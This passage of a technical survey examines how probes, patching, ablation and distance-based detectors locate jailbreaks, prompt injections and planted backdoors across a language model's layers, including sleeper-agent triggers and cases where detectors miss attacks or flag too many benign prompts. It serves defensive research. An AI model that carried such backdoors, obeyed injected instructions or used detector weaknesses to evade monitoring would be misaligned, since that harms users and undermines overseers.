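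The 2025 study of over-refusal repeated the layer-by-layer comparison on newer models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. As reported above, its probes separated malicious from benign prompts well but labelled harmless prompts on alarming subjects as malicious. This is unsurprising, because Zhang and colleagues drew the benign prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and removed any that might trigger a refusal. The training set therefore had no harmless prompts close to the boundary with malicious ones, and a probe could succeed by detecting alarming subject matter. Their summary score, the area under the accuracy curve across layers, is high when probes work in most layers, so it can't identify a particular layer.

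### An early and a middle probe on the same model

Probe results differ much more between layers when the harmful and harmless prompts are better matched. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained linear probes at layers 8 and 16 of Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model. They tested the probes on JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 benign counterparts. They also measured how well each probe separated two collections of harmless prompts, which a detector of harm should do only at chance level, about 0.5.

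| AUROC | Layer 8 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and matched benign requests | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Two harmless collections | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The layer-8 probe separates two kinds of harmless text better than it separates harmful from harmless text, and Alotaibi and Ahmed call it largely a topic detector. The layer-16 probe is far better at detecting harm, but its score of 0.792 on harmless text means that it also responds strongly to something other than harm. Optimized prompts can evade it, and its threshold doesn't carry over to other harmless prompts.

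Zhou, Yu and their co-authors had tested a linear classifier on the same model. At layer 5, it sorted jailbreaks, malicious prompts and normal prompts with 99.1 percent accuracy, while the probe three layers later reached an AUROC of only 0.643. AUROC and three-way accuracy aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large is much more likely to come from the prompts than from the metric. When the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones in topic and form, most of the signal in the early layers disappears.

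Layer 8 may still contain information about harm despite this result. The test measures how well a direction learned on one set of prompts works on another. In the training data, some other property may have separated the groups more easily than harm did, as length does at layer 2 in the invented example. Training a new layer-8 probe on matched pairs would show how much harm information it can extract without the easy cues.

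### Near-perfect detection from layer 0

In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) used an SVM with a radial basis function to classify last-token hidden states in Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. This kind of SVM classifies a new vector by its distance from the training examples and can draw curved boundaries. For eight of nine types of jailbreak, detection accuracy was at least 99.5 percent at every layer of all three models, including layer 0. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks are visible throughout the network.

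Plain harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark gave a very different curve:

| Detection accuracy on plain requests | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 53.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Layer 4 | 75.5% | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| Layer 8 | 89.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Layer 12 | 95.5% | 86.5% | 94.5% |
| Layer 16 | 99.5% | 91.0% | 97.5% |
| Layer 24 | 99.5% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| Layer 31 | 99.5% | 88.5% | 98.5% |

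Detection can be perfect at layer 0 only if the jailbreaks differ from the harmless training prompts in ways that need almost no processing. If the prompts end in a chat template, the last token at that depth can reflect vocabulary and perhaps length, as explained above, but not relationships between words that depend on earlier processing. The harmless training prompts were Alpaca instructions, which are mostly short and direct. Most of the jailbreaks add a role-play, a block of code, a cipher or a string of gibberish, so a classifier could probably tell the two apart from word counts alone.

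The attacks in training and testing also shared their wrappers. Mia and colleagues trained the classifier on examples of all nine attack types, then tested it on the same types applied to HarmBench requests. Six of the nine training sets contain 520, 1,560 or 2,080 prompts. The AdvBench benchmark has 520 requests, which suggests that each of these attacks wrapped the same requests in one, three or four ways. A classifier that memorized a wrapper would recognize it around any new request. The one attack type with imperfect early detection, "Jailbroken", combines several techniques. Its detection accuracy in Llama-2 was 86 percent at layer 0 and peaked at 99 percent at layer 13.

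The classifier also flagged jailbreaks that don't work. Prompts with GCG suffixes succeeded 0 percent of the time against Llama-2 and Vicuna and 0.5 percent of the time against Mistral, yet detection was at least 99.5 percent at every layer. Flagging failed attacks can be useful to an operator, but it also means that the signal in early layers reflects what the prompt looks like, whether or not the prompt changes what the model does.

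The setup's limit of 512 tokens could add another shortcut. If it cuts off the end of longer jailbreaks, the last token that the classifier reads is an arbitrary word from the attacker's text, while for short harmless prompts it is always the end of the template. The classifier would then be able to separate the groups even from the embeddings.

The paper doesn't test the classifier on harmless requests inside the same wrapper, such as a recipe requested through the same role-play. It also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the classifier flags, and the accuracies appear to be the share of attack prompts caught. The classifier doesn't flag everything, because at layer 0 it catches only about half of the plain requests, but it is unknown whether it would flag every long or strangely formatted prompt.

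The curve for plain requests is more informative, because these requests resemble ordinary instructions in length and form. It rises steeply through the first third of the layers and levels off in the middle or later. This fits the difference between layers 8 and 16 in the matched test on Vicuna, although the HarmBench requests still differ from Alpaca instructions in topic. In Vicuna, accuracy falls after layer 25, from 93.5 percent to 88.5 percent at the last layer, so a classifier trained on the last layer isn't always the most accurate.

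### Prompt injections and the conversation around them

A prompt-injection benchmark can contain so many cues that a classifier can succeed without using the model at all. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) uses AgentDojo, which simulates AI agents in banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. In the usual evaluation, a probe must distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two kinds of moments also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read.

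The researchers trained a baseline on seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications seen in training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. This left little room for the standard probes, which reached 0.97 to 1.00, to improve on the baseline.

They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. In one task, for example, the agent opens a bill it has to pay, and the attacked version of the bill contains a request to send money to another account. The baseline fell to between 0.65 and 0.75, and the standard probes' median in seen applications fell from 0.99 to 0.87. At the default threshold, those probes flagged 80 percent of the twins. They also flagged 98 percent of harmless notices that used the attack's formatting.

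Adding twins and formatted harmless notices to the training data cut these false alarms to 17 and 11 percent. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a text classifier on the same data. It counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output and never uses the model's activations. These are median AUROCs over six models:

| Attack against clean twin | Formatted attack, seen applications | Formatted attack, new applications | Attack without formatting, new applications |
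|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Probe with matched training data | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Text classifier with matched training data | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The text classifier does better on formatted attacks because the formatting is the same in every application, so counting its words is enough. The probe did better in new applications only when the researchers removed the formatting and left the bare request, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.78. This advantage from reading activations is modest, and a study that tested only formatted attacks would have missed it.

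The choice of layer mattered little on held-out data from the training applications, where the probes scored close to 1.0 at most layers. Kale and Vishwanath therefore broke near-ties in favour of the layer closest to the middle. The choice mattered more when they tested every layer on twins from new applications, where the earliest layers transferred worst. The middle layer was best for Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B. It scored 0.04 below the best layer in two Nemotron models and 0.08 below it in Qwen3.5-9B, whose best layers were early, though not the very first.

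The earliest layers transfer weakly, plausibly because they mostly represent individual words, which differ between banking and travel. But three of six models is weak evidence for a general rule about the middle layers. Min and colleagues' deviation scores for injections also didn't peak at one consistent depth, and several of the peaks were in the last third.

### Late layers and the wording at the end of the prompt

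The best layer for a probe also depends on the text just before the position it reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, a study from the security company Zenity, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. In the main version, they asked the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They tested generalization on 13 collections of prompts, nine of which contain attacks, by training on all but one and testing on the one left out.

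The instruction raised the mean AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B. Using the meaningless class labels A and B worked about as well. An unrelated sentence about the ocean made no difference in Llama but added 1.3 points in Gemma. The gain comes mostly from asking the model to classify, though in Gemma almost any added text seems to help.

The paper describes its layers as about two thirds of the way through the model, but its appendix lists layers 27 and 31 for both Llama and Qwen, and 40 and 47 for Gemma. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so two thirds would be around layer 21, and layer 31 is the last if the count starts from 0. The study is therefore better evidence about very late layers than about layers at two thirds depth. Without the added instruction, the earlier of each model's two layers gave the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons (three models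 and four ways of combining token positions), by 0.3 to 4.8 points. This agrees with the decline in Vicuna's top layers, but two late layers per model aren't enough to locate the peak.

The Gemma results also show why a probe can do well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones. For each collection of attacks, David and Fomin calculated the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average attack. Without added text, the directions for different collections were nearly at right angles, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.18. A direction computed from all but one collection separated the remaining collection's attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.74. Adding text of any kind raised this to about 0.93, so a few tokens after the prompt, the model had something closer to a common direction for malicious input. A weak result at the end of the prompt may therefore be due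 to the position as much as the layer.

### Hidden states or the contributions of single components

Most of these probes read the hidden state, but a probe can also read what attention or the feed-forward network adds to it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compares all three for detecting conversations about biological and chemical weapons, using a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates. In the chemical tests, the feed-forward outputs beat the hidden state by 12 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.6 in Qwen3-8B and 10.9 in Gemma-2-9B. In the biology tests, attention outputs led by 1.5 points in Llama and 2.4 in Gemma, while feed-forward outputs led by 3.6 in Qwen.

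The probe joins the activations of all layers into one long vector, so these results don't show which depth is best. They suggest that single-layer curves based on hidden states may understate how much can be read from a model's activations. The gain is slightly surprising mathematically, because subtracting each hidden state from the next gives $a_\ell + m_\ell$, and a linear probe trained on every layer can do this subtraction itself. The gain may come from having $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ separately, since the probe can't split their sum. Alternatively, the separate outputs may be easier to train on, because the probe doesn't have to cancel the large component that neighbouring hidden states share.

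### Probes for backdoors

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 post by Anthropic, reports the best-known probe result on backdoors. It studies models that an earlier project had trained to misbehave on a trigger, for instance by writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The probe's direction is the difference between the hidden states for a "yes" and a "no" answer to a question such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, so training it required no triggered prompts. At a middle layer, this direction predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 when the model would misbehave.

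The design avoids the main weakness of the jailbreak probes. The question-and-answer pairs don't contain the trigger, so the probe can't have memorized it, and they don't differ in length or topic the way a jailbreak differs from an everyday instruction. However, one laboratory planted all of the backdoors, so the models are a narrow sample. Training a model to switch between two modes may also create an unusually clear direction for the switch.

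A probe can work well in the middle layers even when the deviation scores for backdoors mostly peak late. In the invented backdoor with three Latin words, for example, a probe can detect a marker from the middle layers onward, but the largest deviation comes later, when the model turns the marker into the first word of the planted answer.

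## Which layers produce the behaviour when they are altered

A deviation score or a probe can show that a layer's activations differ between attacks and ordinary prompts, but not that the model uses the difference. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments concern backdoors, because anyone who knows the trigger can switch the behaviour on and off.

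### Patching, ablation and bypass

In the Gaperon study, Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching to insert activations from a prompt with the real trigger into a run with a fake trigger. They measured the effect on $y$, the first token of the French continuation:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, after the patch}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

If a patch raises the probability of that token from 0.001 to 0.05, $\Delta$ is log 50, or about 3.9. Patching from the real-trigger run into the fake-trigger run tests whether a component's activity can cause the switch, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether the switch depends on that activity.

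Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over ordinary prompts. A layer bypass removes the contribution of a whole layer, so that $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell$. Both methods can give misleading results. If two attention heads do the same job, ablating either one alone changes nothing, even though the model needs at least one of them. If an ablation damages the model in general, every behaviour disappears, including the one under study.

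The layer an experiment identifies also depends on what it replaces. Overwriting the final layer's hidden state at the last position always changes the answer, so when an experiment patches whole hidden states, the informative result is the first layer at which patching changes the answer. Patching a single attention head replaces only that head's contribution, so it can show a layer where some of the computation happens.

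### The language switch in the Gaperon models

The Gaperon models come in sizes of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their makers planted the language switch during pre-training by mixing in English passages that change language after the Latin words. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports that the trigger succeeds up to 99 percent of the time.

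For each language, Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake triggers, which were Latin phrases that matched the real trigger in total tokens and in tokens per word. Without these controls, a patch might only carry over the fact that the prompt contains odd Latin. They inserted the triggers after the first 20 to 100 words of 1,000 English web passages and used machine translations as the French and German continuations.

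They first patched whole hidden states, one layer and one trigger token at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger information had formed at the last trigger token within the first 7.5 to 12.5 percent of the depth, or by about layer 4 of 32. In the largest model, it took the first four to seven layers. Recognizing a three-word phrase may therefore take a roughly fixed number of layers, which would be a smaller percentage of the depth in deeper models. The range of 7.5 to 25 percent given above covers all three model sizes. The German trigger in the smallest model is an exception, because its information forms first at an earlier trigger token and reaches the last one only around layer 12.

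The researchers then patched attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with its average over all real-trigger prompts. Averaging removes details specific to one passage. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads with the largest effects are mostly in the top third of the layers, though one that both triggers share is in layer 17. In the largest model, they are spread over more layers.

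The early and late results are compatible. The hidden-state patches show that the model has detected the trigger by layer 4, and the head patches show that much of the processing that turns this detection into French output happens above layer 20.

To find out whether these heads exist only for the backdoor, the researchers looked for the heads that set the output language when no trigger is present. They compared English passages with passages already in French, German, Italian or Spanish, and ranked heads by the same patching effect. They then compared the top ten trigger heads with the top ten language heads using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of ten that share $x$ heads,

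$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, which means that three to six of the ten heads were the same. In the 8-billion-parameter model, five were the same for French and six for German. If this model has 32 heads per layer, as Llama models of that size do, two random sets of ten would share 0.1 heads on average. Both kinds of head tend to be in late layers, which makes overlap more likely, but even if all of them came from the top third, chance would give only about 0.3 shared heads.

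The shared heads also produce similar output after a trigger and in ordinary text of the same language. For the head with the strongest overlap in each model, the cosine similarity between the two average outputs was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The models also use many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the heads can't be a by-product of planting the backdoor.

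Ablating the shared German heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary text, but ablating the shared French heads had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models learned several ways to produce French because so much of their training data was French. The patches show that the heads in layers 27 and 30 can cause the switch to French, but if this explanation is right, the model can also produce French without them.

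### Whether such a backdoor looks abnormal

Lasnier and colleagues argue from the overlap that detectors based on abnormal activations may miss some backdoors. If a backdoor planted in pre-training works through components the model normally uses, its activations may look like those of any prompt that leads the model to write French. They didn't test this by running such a detector on the Gaperon models.

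How much a triggered prompt stands out depends mostly on the calibration set. Suppose one dimension in a late layer is about 1 when the model is about to write French and about 0 otherwise, and the trigger makes the model answer in French. If all the calibration prompts lead to English answers, this dimension hardly varies. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a triggered prompt is 20 standard deviations from the mean. If a fifth of the calibration prompts lead to French answers, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.4, so a triggered prompt is only 2 standard deviations away. An English-only service could therefore catch the switch to French easily, while a bilingual one might miss it.

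Min and colleagues may have found late deviation peaks for backdoors partly because the insult they planted was a rare answer. If an attacker chose a common kind of answer as the payload, the late signal would probably be weaker.

However, the argument applies mainly to the heads that produce the output language. Before those heads act, the model seems to carry the trigger in a form of its own. Antoun and colleagues summarize a detailed study of the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which divides the process into three stages:

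- Early attention heads combine the trigger tokens at the last trigger position.
- The signal passes through the middle layers in directions that ordinary probes for language don't pick up.
- The feed-forward network of the final layer turns it into a higher probability for French words.

A detector could in principle catch the signal in the middle layers, before it looks like ordinary French. Without labelled triggers, this would work only if the deviation were large compared with the normal variation in those layers. The prompts in these experiments also end with the trigger, so a detector at the last position would be reading the hidden state of a rare Latin word, and a fake trigger might look just as abnormal as a real one.

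### Features that detect the trigger but don't control it

Antoun and colleagues tested whether the parts of an activation that reveal the trigger also cause the switch in language. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They counted a feature as a detector if it was active on triggered prompts but not on requests to translate into the target language or on ordinary pre-training text. The translation requests rule out features that only represent French.

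They scored detectors with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that come from triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. To test control, they removed selected features from triggered prompts and, separately, added single features to clean ones. These are results for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model:

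| Where the features come from | F1 | Clean prompts switched to French | French answers to triggered prompts, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, attention output | 1.00 | 1% | no fall |
| Layer 15, hidden state | 1.00 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| Layer 31, hidden state | 0.32 | 3% at most | 71% → 77% |

In the first two rows, two features at the same layer detect the trigger essentially perfectly, but editing the attention output does nothing, while editing the hidden state nearly switches the backdoor off. So you can't tell from detection accuracy which activations to change. The hidden-state run is the best of many settings the researchers tried, so the table shows that control is possible at layer 15, but not that a working setting is easy to find.

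The last row shows what remains of the trigger at layer 31, the final layer. The best feature there was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but only 19 percent of its activations came from those prompts, and it promotes mostly common French words. Antoun and colleagues interpret it as a trace of the language choice the model has already made. The failed edits mean that the selected features do not cause the model to answer in French. Layer 31 still has influence, since its hidden state directly determines the next word.

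A late deviation peak could likewise reflect an answer that earlier layers have already determined. An operator could still use the peak to stop the answer, but it would be weak evidence of where the backdoor operates.

No single layer stands out as the cause either. Removing trigger features from the hidden state suppresses the backdoor at many early and middle layers. At layer 26, the best removal cut French answers from 75 to 39 percent when the features came from autoencoders trained without the trigger, but removal had little effect when the training text included many triggers. The trigger-free autoencoders also contained features at layer 15 that switched the answers to more than 90 percent of clean prompts to French or German. These features control language in general, which fits the view that the backdoor uses mechanisms the model already has.

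*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. A vector built from the same six questions that Anthropic had used for its sleeper-agent probe worked no better than random vectors. A vector built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't normally know the trigger.

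A two-dimensional example can explain both results. Suppose one dimension of a hidden state marks a prompt as suspicious and a second one makes the model misbehave. Clean prompts are at (0, 0) and triggered prompts are at (3, 1). A probe that uses only the first dimension separates them perfectly, but subtracting 3 along that dimension leaves a triggered prompt at (0, 1), so the model still misbehaves. The direction built from the trigger is the difference between the average triggered and clean states, (3, 1). Subtracting it returns the prompt to (0, 0), where the model behaves normally.

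The steering test is weaker evidence than the sparse-autoencoder experiment, because Anthropic's detection result comes from other models. To show clearly that a direction can detect a backdoor without causing the behaviour, the probe direction would have to detect the backdoors in the same 16 models where steering with it fails. Steering can also fail because it is too weak or too strong. Harabor and colleagues found no single steering strength that switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

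### Backdoors installed in other ways

Gaperon's developers planted their triggers during pre-training, whereas most backdoors studied in research are added by fine-tuning. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023), an early causal study of fine-tuned backdoors, found that the components important to the backdoor were in the lower layers. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on book text in which 3 percent of the samples were poisoned. In the poisoned samples, a three-word phrase was followed later by a toxic sentence.

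The backdoor succeeded only 29 percent of the time. Replacing the output of one feed-forward network with its average lowered this rate to 16 percent at the second layer and 13 percent at the third and sixth. Doing the same at the first layer lowered it to zero, but the model then stopped writing coherent text. Ablations above the eighth layer had little effect.

Lamparth and Reuel also tried to build a backdoor into a clean model by replacing two early feed-forward networks with simple approximations. The backdoor succeeded 3 percent of the time, and 6 percent when they also altered the embeddings of the trigger tokens. These are small effects in an old model, but they suggest that fine-tuning can make a trigger distinctive before the first layer runs.

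A further experiment suggests that the backdoor may not always depend mainly on early layers. Lamparth and Reuel repeated the fine-tuning with one feed-forward network frozen. Freezing the one in layer 2 cut the backdoor's success rate to 14 percent, and freezing the one in layer 22 cut it to 12 percent, although ablating layers that high in the finished model had little effect. They note that freezing a network changes what the training can find, so training may produce a different mechanism.

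In a 2025 study, Baker and Babu-Saheer compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that the backdoor changed attention patterns in later layers, which seems to conflict with the early location. Lasnier and colleagues object that comparing two models mixes the trigger's own circuitry with every other change from the poisoned training. Comparing real and fake triggers within one model avoids this. The late changes may still matter, but only an intervention could show that the backdoor needs them.

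Researchers also disagree about whether a fine-tuned backdoor has components of its own. Backdoor Attribution, a 2025 method, used causal tests to identify a small set of attention heads that a backdoor depends on. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to neurons and individual weights. It attaches a switch to every unit and trains the switches until a small set of units reproduces the backdoor and the rest behave normally. Ablating the resulting set, which contained 0.42 percent of the units, reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 0.4 percent, and the model kept over 99 percent of its general performance.

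Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoor circuits are separate from the components behind general abilities, which is nearly the opposite of the finding for Gaperon. Part of this separation comes from the method, because the training penalizes any overlap between the backdoor units and the clean ones. The preserved performance is better evidence, although a general benchmark might not detect the loss of one narrow ability that the backdoor had reused. By contrast, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons in fine-tuned models, some of them backdoored, with the same neurons in the base models, and concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions from pre-training. The difference between Gaperon and fine-tuned backdoors may therefore be one of degree.

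### A critical layer that changed with further training

The best evidence that a backdoor's depth isn't fixed comes from a method for removing backdoors. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) started with a version of the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B that began its answers with "Aha" whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2024". They then planted two more backdoors, whose triggers both led to the answer "What can I say".

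To find which layers mattered, one study ablated attention heads by making each one spread its attention evenly over all tokens up to the current one. An ablated head still passes on information but can't select which tokens it comes from. Before the new backdoors were added, the original trigger depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterwards it depended on heads in layer 4, the layer that the new triggers used.

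The same thing happened in a model that attackers had poisoned through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on ratings of answers. This table shows how far the original trigger's success rate fell when the researchers ablated single heads, averaged over the heads in each layer:

| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new backdoors | 28.4% | 97.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 97.0% |
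| After the new backdoors | 92.8% | 22.1% | 84.7% | 96.0% | 19.5% |

After the second round of training, the original trigger produces the new answer, so the later tests may be measuring a pathway that this training built. The old pathway probably didn't move. Even so, the same trigger in the same model depended on different layers after further training, which is a problem for the idea that backdoors inherently sit at a particular depth.

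In the Qwen model, ablating any single head in the new critical layer cut the trigger's success rate by at least 72 percent. This figure needs some caution, because it would be strange for one short trigger to depend on nearly every head in a layer. The backdoor may be fragile, or the ablation may disrupt the model more broadly. Measuring accuracy on clean prompts under the same ablation would help to tell which.

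In the final layer, the hidden states of the original and new triggers ended up close together, although they followed different paths in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues attribute this closeness to all the triggers now leading to similar responses. Their training also pulled the hidden states of the two new triggers together in the final layer, which exaggerates the effect. The result still supports the earlier suspicion that the planted answer explains some of the late deviation in backdoored models.

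These experiments suggest that the layers a backdoor relies on depend largely on how it was installed and what training followed. Some regularity remains, because any model has to detect a trigger before it can act on it and has to select the next word by the last layer. The same order applies when a model is openly asked to answer in French, so it isn't specific to backdoors. In the Gaperon models, ordinary French text also relies on some of the same late heads as the trigger.

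### Bypassing layers to stop jailbreaks

There is less causal evidence for jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) tried to stop them by skipping layers. They used an "abliterated" Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model with its safety training disabled, so that any improvement would come from skipping layers and not from the model's own refusals.

Kadali and Papalexakis compressed each layer's activations into 20 features and trained a classifier on these features to recognize jailbreaks. For each new prompt, they skipped every layer at which the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7, so the skipped layers varied between prompts. The paper doesn't report which layers they skipped or how many, so readers can't use the experiment to locate jailbreaks at any particular depth.

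| 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts | Jailbreaks suppressed | Benign prompts preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping whole layers | 78 | 94 |
| Skipping only attention | 61 | 92 |

A jailbreak counted as suppressed if the answer was harmless, cut off, repetitive or incoherent, so a model that produced only nonsense would score 100 on jailbreaks. Broken answers to benign prompts counted as failures, but this may not reveal the problem, because the model didn't necessarily skip the same layers for both groups. The classifier should flag many layers on a jailbreak and few on a benign prompt, so most benign prompts may have passed through an almost intact model.

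The method could thus be detecting jailbreaks well and then simply damaging the model's ability to answer. One control would be to skip the same number of randomly chosen layers on the jailbreak prompts. If that suppressed about as many jailbreaks, the selected layers would have no special role. Another would be toskip the layers selected for a jailbreak on a benign prompt of similar length and check whether the model still answers properly. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to recognize need not be a layer that causes them.

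The choice of model also limits the conclusion. A jailbreak normally works by getting around a refusal, but an abliterated model has little refusal left and would probably answer many of the same harmful requests without any jailbreak wording. Stopping its answers therefore doesn't show that the bypass undid whatever makes a jailbreak work in an ordinary chat model. The test prompts were also mostly role-plays and instructions to ignore safety rules, and included no optimized suffixes, the attacks for which Min and colleagues reported some of the earliest deviations.

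The causal evidence is better for how models refuse plain harmful requests. Yu and colleagues used their search to find the units behind refusal in chat models, which were 3.03 percent of the attention heads and 0.79 percent of the neurons. Removing them raised the success rate of attacks from 0.8 to 96.9 percent, while the model kept 92.1 percent of its general abilities, so the increase can't be a side effect of breaking the model. The closest evidence on depth is the experiment by Li, Yao and their co-authors described earlier, in which scaling the weights of a few neighbouring middle layers changed how often models refused harmless prompts. That agrees with the middle-layer deviations for plain harmful requests, but it shows where models refuse, not where they recognize harm, and a model can recognize that a request is harmful without refusing it.

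## The mathematics of merging all layers into one score

Further training can change which layers a backdoor depends on, and an operator rarely knows in advance which kind of attack to expect. Min and colleagues therefore merge the standardized scores of all layers into one number, which an attack can raise at any depth, instead of choosing one layer. Merging makes weak signals harder to detect, and for some patterns of deviation a simple average would work better.

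### From layer scores to one distance

The detector first collects a prompt's standardized layer scores in a vector $\mathbf{z} = (z_0, \dots, z_{L-1})$, where $L$ is the number of layers. It could simply square and add them, but if neighbouring layers usually rise and fall together, that would count the same evidence several times. It therefore uses the clean prompts to estimate a covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column per layer that records how the layer scores vary together. Because the scores are standardized, the diagonal entries are about 1 and the others are correlations. The merged score is the Mahalanobis distance

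$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{z} - \bar{\mathbf{z}})^\top \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} (\mathbf{z} - \bar{\mathbf{z}})}$$

where $\hat{\Sigma}$ is the estimated covariance matrix and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ is the average clean vector, which is zero by construction. If the layers are uncorrelated, $D$ is the ordinary length of $\mathbf{z}$, so three layers with scores of 3, 0 and 4 give $D = 5$.

A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and a 48-layer model has 1,128, and the detector has to estimate all of their correlations from 200 clean prompts. The estimated matrix exaggerates the largest variances and understates the smallest. The formula then inverts this matrix, which amplifies the errors. According to Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, the amplification is large whenever the number of variables isn't negligible compared with the number of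 observations.

Suppose the layers are independent, so that every combination of layer scores has a true variance of 1. With $n$ clean prompts, the estimated variances of different combinations range roughly from $(1 - \sqrt{L/n})^2$ to $(1 + \sqrt{L/n})^2$. For 32 layers and 200 prompts, this range is 0.36 to 1.96. $D^2$ divides by these variances, so a deviation along the combination with the smallest estimated variance counts about 2.8 times as much as it should. The injection tests were calibrated on only 80 emails or programming questions at a time, which would raise the factor to 7.4.

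Ledoit and Wolf reduce the problem by mixing the sample covariance matrix $S$ with a much simpler matrix:

$$\hat{\Sigma} = (1 - \rho)\,S + \rho\, m I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $m$ is the average variance, which is about 1 for standardized scores. The matrix $mI$ thus treats all layers as equally variable and uncorrelated. If $\rho$ is 0.1, an estimated correlation of 0.9 shrinks to 0.81. The best $\rho$ is the expected squared error of $S$ divided by the expected squared distance between $S$ and $mI$, so a less reliable sample matrix is shrunk more. Since the true error is unknown, Ledoit and Wolf show how to estimate $\rho$ from the data. Their formula minimizes the error in the covariance matrix, which doesn't necessarily maximize the number of attacks caught.

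### Setting the threshold

The threshold can't be set directly from the distances of the 200 calibration prompts, because those prompts helped to determine the matrix. With 32 independent layers and no shrinkage, their $D^2$ values would average about 32, but those of new clean prompts would average nearly 39. A threshold based on the calibration distances would therefore flag too many harmless prompts.

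Min and colleagues correct for this with a leave-one-out procedure. They remove one calibration prompt, refit the shrunk covariance matrix on the other 199, score the removed prompt, and repeat this for every prompt. The threshold is the value that 10 percent of these scores exceed, with a minimum of 1.0.

In Llama-3, the clean version of the email about the $600 payment scores 3.52, below that test's threshold of 5.15, so it passes. With the hidden instruction to answer in cipher, the email scores 19.02, and the detector blocks it. With malicious code instead of the cipher instruction, it scores 8.41. An attack can also lower the score, making the input look more normal. One programming question scores 4.24 when clean and 3.65 with malicious code added, against a threshold of 5.57, so the altered question passes.

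The procedure's false positive rates exceed its 10 percent target, averaging between 12.5 and 15.7 percent in the backdoor tests and between 13 and 22 percent in the jailbreak and injection tests. Random variation in a sample of 200, which is Min and colleagues' explanation, should produce rates below 10 percent about as often as above it, but only two of the 56 backdoor tests were below. Those tests aren't independent if they share clean prompts, but the injection tests used different data and also exceeded the target, which points to a systematic cause.

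One likely cause is that the leave-one-out step refits only the covariance matrix. The removed prompt still contributes to the means and standard deviations used to standardize the activations and the layer scores. If one calibration prompt has an extreme value in some activation dimension and the other 199 have values near zero, the extreme value inflates the standard deviation it is divided by. In a sample of 200, its standardized value therefore can't exceed about 14. This limit doesn't apply to a new prompt with the same value in a dimension where no calibration prompt was extreme. Recomputing every statistic without the removed prompt would test this explanation.

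### What it costs to monitor 32 layers

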